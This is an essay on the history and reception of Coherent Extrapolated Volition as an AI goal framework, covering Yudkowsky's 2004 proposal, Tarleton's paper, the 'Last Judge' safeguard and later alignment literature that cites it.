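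Goertzel and Pitt came to prefer the name Coherent Blended Volition, partly because readers had mistaken the earlier idea for an average. A blend combines the essential parts of different views into a new whole, and the people involved have to agree that it includes enough of their own views. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do this blending themselves through long discussions with opponents, supported by new internet tools. Actual agreement gives the result an authority that a prediction lacks. But like the consensus Gabriel looks for, it may preserve mistakes that everyone shares. It also requires a worldwide conversation of a kind that has never taken place, although Goertzel and Pitt thought the tools would be easier to build than an AI that could perform CEV.

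### The Last Judge

The procedure might have gone wrong even with strong agreement. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only 1 (proceed) or 0 (stop). He hadn't decided whether the design needed one and left that question to a future theory of Friendly AI.

The judge could stop a selfish majority. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would care about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm the voters themselves. He called this a real possibility but, as with the bill of rights, refused to change the procedure to prevent it. He would let programmers switch the AI off but not steer it.

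However, using an off switch repeatedly is a way of steering the result. Programmers who can try *n* versions and keep the one they like have up to log₂ *n* bits of influence over it. Yudkowsky would allow three tries, or about 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries would give four bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many should rethink the approach.

The harder problem for the judge is knowing when to reject an outcome. Yudkowsky pointed out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea. A good future would probably contain something just as shocking to people today. A judge who rejected whatever seemed appalling would therefore block moral progress, but a more tolerant judge would be more likely to approve a disaster.

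Arbital describes a more elaborate check for the selfish majority:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and these decide only whether to accept or reject the general result.
3. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power.
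4. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes reject that as well, the AI shuts down.

This avoids relying on a single human judge, who could be shocked, but it gives the project's supporters a veto that nobody else has. The check also uses extrapolation, so an AI that extrapolates badly may misjudge the contributors in the same way as everyone else, an error that would not affect a human judge's own decision.

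An exchange in February 2011 raised the question of whether a safeguard that could be added to any design is a reason to prefer CEV. The Last Judge is not, because a machine that maximized pleasure could also have one, who would presumably reject a universe full of tiny, ecstatic minds. Adding a judge makes CEV safer, but it doesn't make CEV better than a rival design that also has one.

Yudkowsky argued that CEV has a built-in safeguard. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having an AI act on them, the AI would replace itself or shut down. A machine that maximizes pleasure has no such reason to stop. The safeguard is an advantage, but it depends on the AI predicting people's extrapolated wishes correctly. If the AI gets them wrong, it may also fail to notice that people would want it to stop, and CEV then needs an outside check as much as any other design.

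### The complaint that CEV is too vague

Some critics complain that CEV is too loosely specified for anyone to refute. Yudkowsky said of his own text, "It doesn't say how to do it", and Tarleton refers in his abstract to "underspecified and uncertain areas for further research". Goertzel and Pitt thought that choosing among the many ways to implement CEV would take subtle human judgments with no rigorous basis. Defenders can also blame a bad result on the particular version of CEV rather than on the idea itself. According to Arbital, if extrapolated wishes fail to cohere anywhere, the designers probably extrapolated them in a silly way and should think again.

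The complaint is fair when applied to the general idea, but particular versions can fail. Cederborg's calculation showed that one way of running the parliament fails, and Yudkowsky accepted the result. Yudkowsky also suggested a limited search in 2004. The AI could vary how far it extrapolates and try one alternative order for the steps. If neither change produced agreement, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

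In the comment on ideal advisors, Yudkowsky defended the approach by comparing it to chess. Telling a program to make "good moves" is useless, but defining a good move as one that leads to a win gives it something to approximate, even if no computer is fast enough to play perfectly. He thought that adding true beliefs to a model of someone's mind and giving it longer to think was a promising definition of the same kind. But he admitted that human decisions are messy and that nobody had worked out how to get a consistent set of goals from them. CEV also has no agreed test of whether the AI has extrapolated a person correctly, whereas the rules of chess determine who has won.

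## How the paper recast the 2004 text and how it was received

Yudkowsky's 2004 text could put off an academic reader before it reaches its proposal. He introduced it as an update to part of "Friendly AI theory", as if the reader already followed that theory. He expected the text to stay current until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". He later added that the insight had taken two days but the text was still mostly right. He also warned that "artificial intelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind and said "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

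The jokes continue through the explanation. Fred, the man who wants the diamond, is a hunter-gatherer from the Islets of Langerhans, which are clusters of cells in the pancreas. Yudkowsky also imagines a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. He uses this example to make the serious point that calling a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't mean that it extrapolates anyone's volition. But in the opening sections he argues with examples about boxes, bananas and genies, and he cites no philosophers.

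Tarleton begins his abstract with "The field of machine ethics" and describes what that field is trying to do. He writes about the goals that we would "upon reflection" want intelligent agents to have, which a moral philosopher could understand without having read Yudkowsky. The words "Friendly" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the abstract, and "coherent", "extrapolated" and "volition" appear only in the paper's title. Tarleton cites two works, Yudkowsky's text and the one on artificial moral agents, and promises to compare their approaches.

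### What changed besides the wording

Tarleton kept Yudkowsky's main advice, to give the machine a way of finding its goals. But Yudkowsky had surrounded that advice with warnings about its importance. He divided Friendly AI into three problems:

1. keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the machine rewrites itself;
2. choosing something good for the machine to do;
3. designing the framework for that goal so that the machine doesn't wipe out humanity.

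Yudkowsky considered the third problem the hardest. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. CEV was his answer to the second problem, and he complained that people spent too much time on that problem because it was the most fun to argue about. He compared them to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before they have any prospect of a fight.

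The abstract covers only the second problem. This suits machine ethics, where researchers were already comparing ways to give a machine moral standards, but it could lead them to think that choosing the goals was the main obstacle. Yudkowsky thought the designers' intentions would make no difference until someone had solved the technical problems. Tarleton may well have agreed and left this out because an abstract is short.

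The paper also gives less attention to coherence. Tarleton writes "we" without specifying whose goals count or what the machine should do when people disagree, although Yudkowsky had proposed rules for both. These would be among the first questions to ask in a field with many rival moral theories.

In one respect, the abstract is clearer than the original. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky later said that his text had run together two things, CEV as the process that an AI runs first and CEV as "a Nice Place to Live". Someone might accept the first and still hate the idea of living permanently under a machine that kept acting on their predicted wishes. Tarleton's abstract is plainly about the first, since it describes a system for discovering what goals to give the agents. (The wiki also reports that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately, which makes too much of his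 joke about the two days.)

The two documents also treat unfinished work differently. Yudkowsky expected to replace his measures of spread, muddle and distance once he had worked out more of the theory, and he described the extrapolation itself as the AI doing "something complicated". His text reads like one researcher's notes on a plan he means to finish himself. In his abstract, Tarleton offers the "underspecified and uncertain areas" as topics for further research, inviting others to work on them.

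### Whether Tarleton had a co-author

In February 2011 Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong the opening of a planned book, *Ethics and Superintelligence*. A commenter quoted a linked paper's passage about a singleton as evidence that Yudkowsky thought a singleton desirable. On 14 February Tarleton replied that the paper was "written by Roko and me, not Eliezer", and that it didn't try to represent Yudkowsky's opinions perfectly. The commenter accepted the correction and noticed another mistake, because the passage recommended *assuming* a singleton when planning for Friendly AI, which is different from wanting one.

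Roko is evidently Roko Mijic, who had been working on the same subject. On 12 March 2010, in a blog post called *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Ben Goertzel summarised five properties that Mijic wanted a superintelligence to have:

- **Meta-algorithm:** the AI gets most of its goals from human minds while it is running, and programmers write in few of them beforehand.
- **Factually correct beliefs:** the AI corrects preferences that depend on false beliefs.
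- **Singleton:** people build only one superintelligence, and it takes control of the whole reachable future.
- **Reflection:** people's preferences are open to revision, as in Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", a method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together.
- **Preference aggregation:** the AI combines the preferences of a whole group.

The singleton entry is almost identical to the passage the commenter quoted eleven months later, so the linked paper must have drawn on Mijic's list or shared a source with it.

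It is less clear whether the linked paper was the 2010 report. Tarleton is an author of both, both are about CEV, and Mijic's "meta-algorithm" resembles the "meta-level approach" in the report's subtitle. But the institute's report names only Tarleton, and the abstract doesn't mention a singleton. The abstract's "we" could refer to two authors, though academics who write alone also use it. An earlier version by both men seems most likely, but the linked paper may instead have been the same text with a different credit, or a separate paper.

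If the report grew out of the joint paper, Mijic deserves some credit for its framework, and Tarleton's disclaimer probably applies to it as well. The report would then be Tarleton and Mijic's interpretation of CEV, and it would be wrong to quote it as Yudkowsky's own position.

In his post, Goertzel found Mijic's framework broader and clearer than Yudkowsky's, and because it had separate parts, he could accept some and question others. He liked the meta-algorithm, reflection and aggregation. He thought it was too early to decide on a singleton, and he worried about correcting beliefs too strictly, since it is hard to predict how someone who has built a life around a false belief would react to the truth.

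Goertzel then compared the same list with his own proposal, Coherent Aggregated Volition, which stays close to the values people already hold and would work with or without a singleton. The proposal doesn't include reflection, although he suggested a weak version that would count only the views people express in a reflective mood, and not, for example, those they express in a rage. He objected to Yudkowsky's account of volition. He rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie and the AI decides that he doesn't really want to, and said he would be extremely wary of any machine that treated him that way.

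### Readers on LessWrong

CEV had critics before Tarleton wrote about it. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called it an improvement on the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines, which had used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. But he thought the institute still paid too little attention to politics before superintelligence arrives. Since such criticism predates Tarleton's paper, criticism of CEV after 2010 is not evidence that the critic had read it.

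In another LessWrong discussion in 2011, Muehlhauser argued that the philosophical foundations of Friendly AI needed more scrutiny, and he mentioned Tarleton's paper among the work others had done. He described it as a comparison of CEV with an alternative from "Wallach & Collin". The abstract describes the paper the same way, with the same apparent mistake in Colin Allen's name, so his description doesn't show what he thought of the argument or whether he had read beyond the first page.

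Yudkowsky didn't discuss the paper in his answer. He said he became suspicious when people talked about the importance of raising questions, because many of them never intended to answer any. He wanted them to propose something better or show where the evidence pointed. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's book draft, a commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky similarly asked for a concrete case in which CEV would fail and a computational procedure that would do better. Muehlhauser promised the case in a later chapter and said the procedure was probably beyond the scope of the book.

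This was a demanding standard for a paper like Tarleton's. A list of underspecified areas helps a newcomer who wants a research topic, but Yudkowsky already knew that CEV was underspecified. In the same discussion with Muehlhauser, he said the institute's main open moral question was how to extract an extrapolated volition from a messy human mind. A paper would have helped him much only if it proposed a way to do that.

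LessWrong readers kept the paper on their reading lists. The wiki lists it second, after Yudkowsky's text, but explains CEV with Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes and his poetic definition. In 2015 an online group reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) listed the paper directly after Yudkowsky's own writings, but its assigned text on CEV was a chapter of Bostrom's book. By then Muehlhauser had abandoned his own book and told readers to wait for Bostrom's, which he called "far superior".

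Tarleton wrote his paper to explain CEV to readers outside the institute's circle, but Bostrom's book seems to have taken over that role. Bostrom also gave a general name, "indirect normativity", to the strategy of having a machine work out its standards instead of giving them to it directly. Tarleton's "meta-level approach" means nearly the same thing, but later writers adopted Bostrom's term.

### Scholars and machine ethicists

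Scholarly citations of Tarleton's paper are hard to find. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses it for a substantive point, quoting the sentence about extrapolating our volition once and acting on it. Sarma (2017) cites it alongside Yudkowsky's text in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but only to identify CEV.

Sarma's own argument is that CEV needs only an outcome that satisfies everyone, though people may mistakenly think it requires them to agree or would make them agree. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but if there is only one, they may have a conflict that no amount of reflection removes. He concludes that nobody can judge how well a machine would serve human values without knowing what physical resources it controls.

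This correction is helpful but covers only some disagreements. A second apple, for example, would not help two people who disagree about whether anyone should eat meat. Sarma could have made the whole argument without Tarleton's paper, and the citation is a courtesy to the reader.

Tarleton named machine ethicists as his audience in the abstract, and one of the best known had little patience with the institute's concerns. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, published in The New York Times, Allen (2011) wrote that he was sceptical about the singularity, the predicted moment when machines suddenly surpass human intelligence. He added that even if "artificial intelligence" was not an oxymoron, "friendly A.I." would require considerable scientific progress on several fronts. He was writing about a whole movement and not replying to Tarleton, but the essay suggests how he might have received a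 paper about CEV.

Allen's doubts were more about the machines than the ethics. In the comments, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that a machine has to respond suitably to each new situation, as a wise person would, and needn't follow moral principles at all. He thought there were no rules for responding this way. Allen largely agreed, writing that the rules offered by ethical theories are less general than their supporters claim, and that no higher principle settles conflicts between rules of thumb.

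That is very close to Tarleton's reason for not programming a normative theory. Allen and Dancy drew a different lesson from it because they were thinking about machines that need good judgment in particular cases, perhaps learned from examples as children do. Such machines don't require knowledge of what humanity would want in the long run. Tarleton's argument could appeal to Allen only if Allen also took seriously a machine powerful enough to require that knowledge, and in 2011 he thought people who expected general AI soon were too optimistic.

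### CEV since then

Yudkowsky's plans for CEV later became more modest. In 2004 he wanted the initial dynamic to implement it, and he said the text described his current plans. The later account on Arbital presents CEV as the best target for a superintelligence that acts on its own, but only if its makers are confident they can align it perfectly with something so complicated. It suggests that a project's members might agree on CEV as the goal for their second AI, after a more limited first one.

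This change weakens the practical case for CEV more than the philosophical one. Tarleton's abstract recommends CEV for agents with at least human-level intelligence, but on Yudkowsky's later view, the makers of the first such agent would need a different solution. They could still regard CEV as the right goal for later, if the first machine leaves them time to attempt it.

Recent research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly uses CEV as a point of comparison. *A theory of appropriateness*, the 2024 paper that doubts whether humans share a moral core, calls CEV perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. The paper describes this idea as not very useful, but recommends Yudkowsky's text for stating openly what other alignment researchers tend only to assume.

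*Positive Alignment* treats CEV as a historical precursor, credits it to Yudkowsky, and cites Bostrom for "indirect normativity". Like CEV, it questions people's current wishes, but it doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint that could be extrapolated. Its goals are also more immediate, since it calls for AI systems to support people's flourishing during their development and use.

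*Position*, which also credits Yudkowsky and cites Bostrom, keeps the idealized target but objects that CEV's only test of a right answer is what people would want. It argues that half of its own minimum requirements, accuracy and competence, is already implicit in CEV, because a machine can't work out what people would want "if we knew more" without getting the facts right. Stating these requirements separately is useful because researchers can check them now, whereas nobody can yet compare a machine's answer with humanity's extrapolated wishes.

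A closer parallel to Tarleton's project is *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which presents an established method from moral philosophy to developers of large language models. The method involves seeking a fit between considered moral judgments, moral principles and relevant background theories, and revising any of them when they conflict. The paper focuses on Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains a model using a written set of principles.

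Like CEV, this approach assumes that present moral views will need correction. But people can revise those views themselves and publish the resulting principles, whereas in CEV a machine predicts where reflection would lead. The similarity doesn't suggest any influence from Tarleton, since both approaches resemble Rawls's much older method. Both papers also aim to get moral philosophers and AI researchers to use each other's work. According to the 2025 paper, few alignment papers cite wide reflective equilibrium and few moral philosophers study language models.
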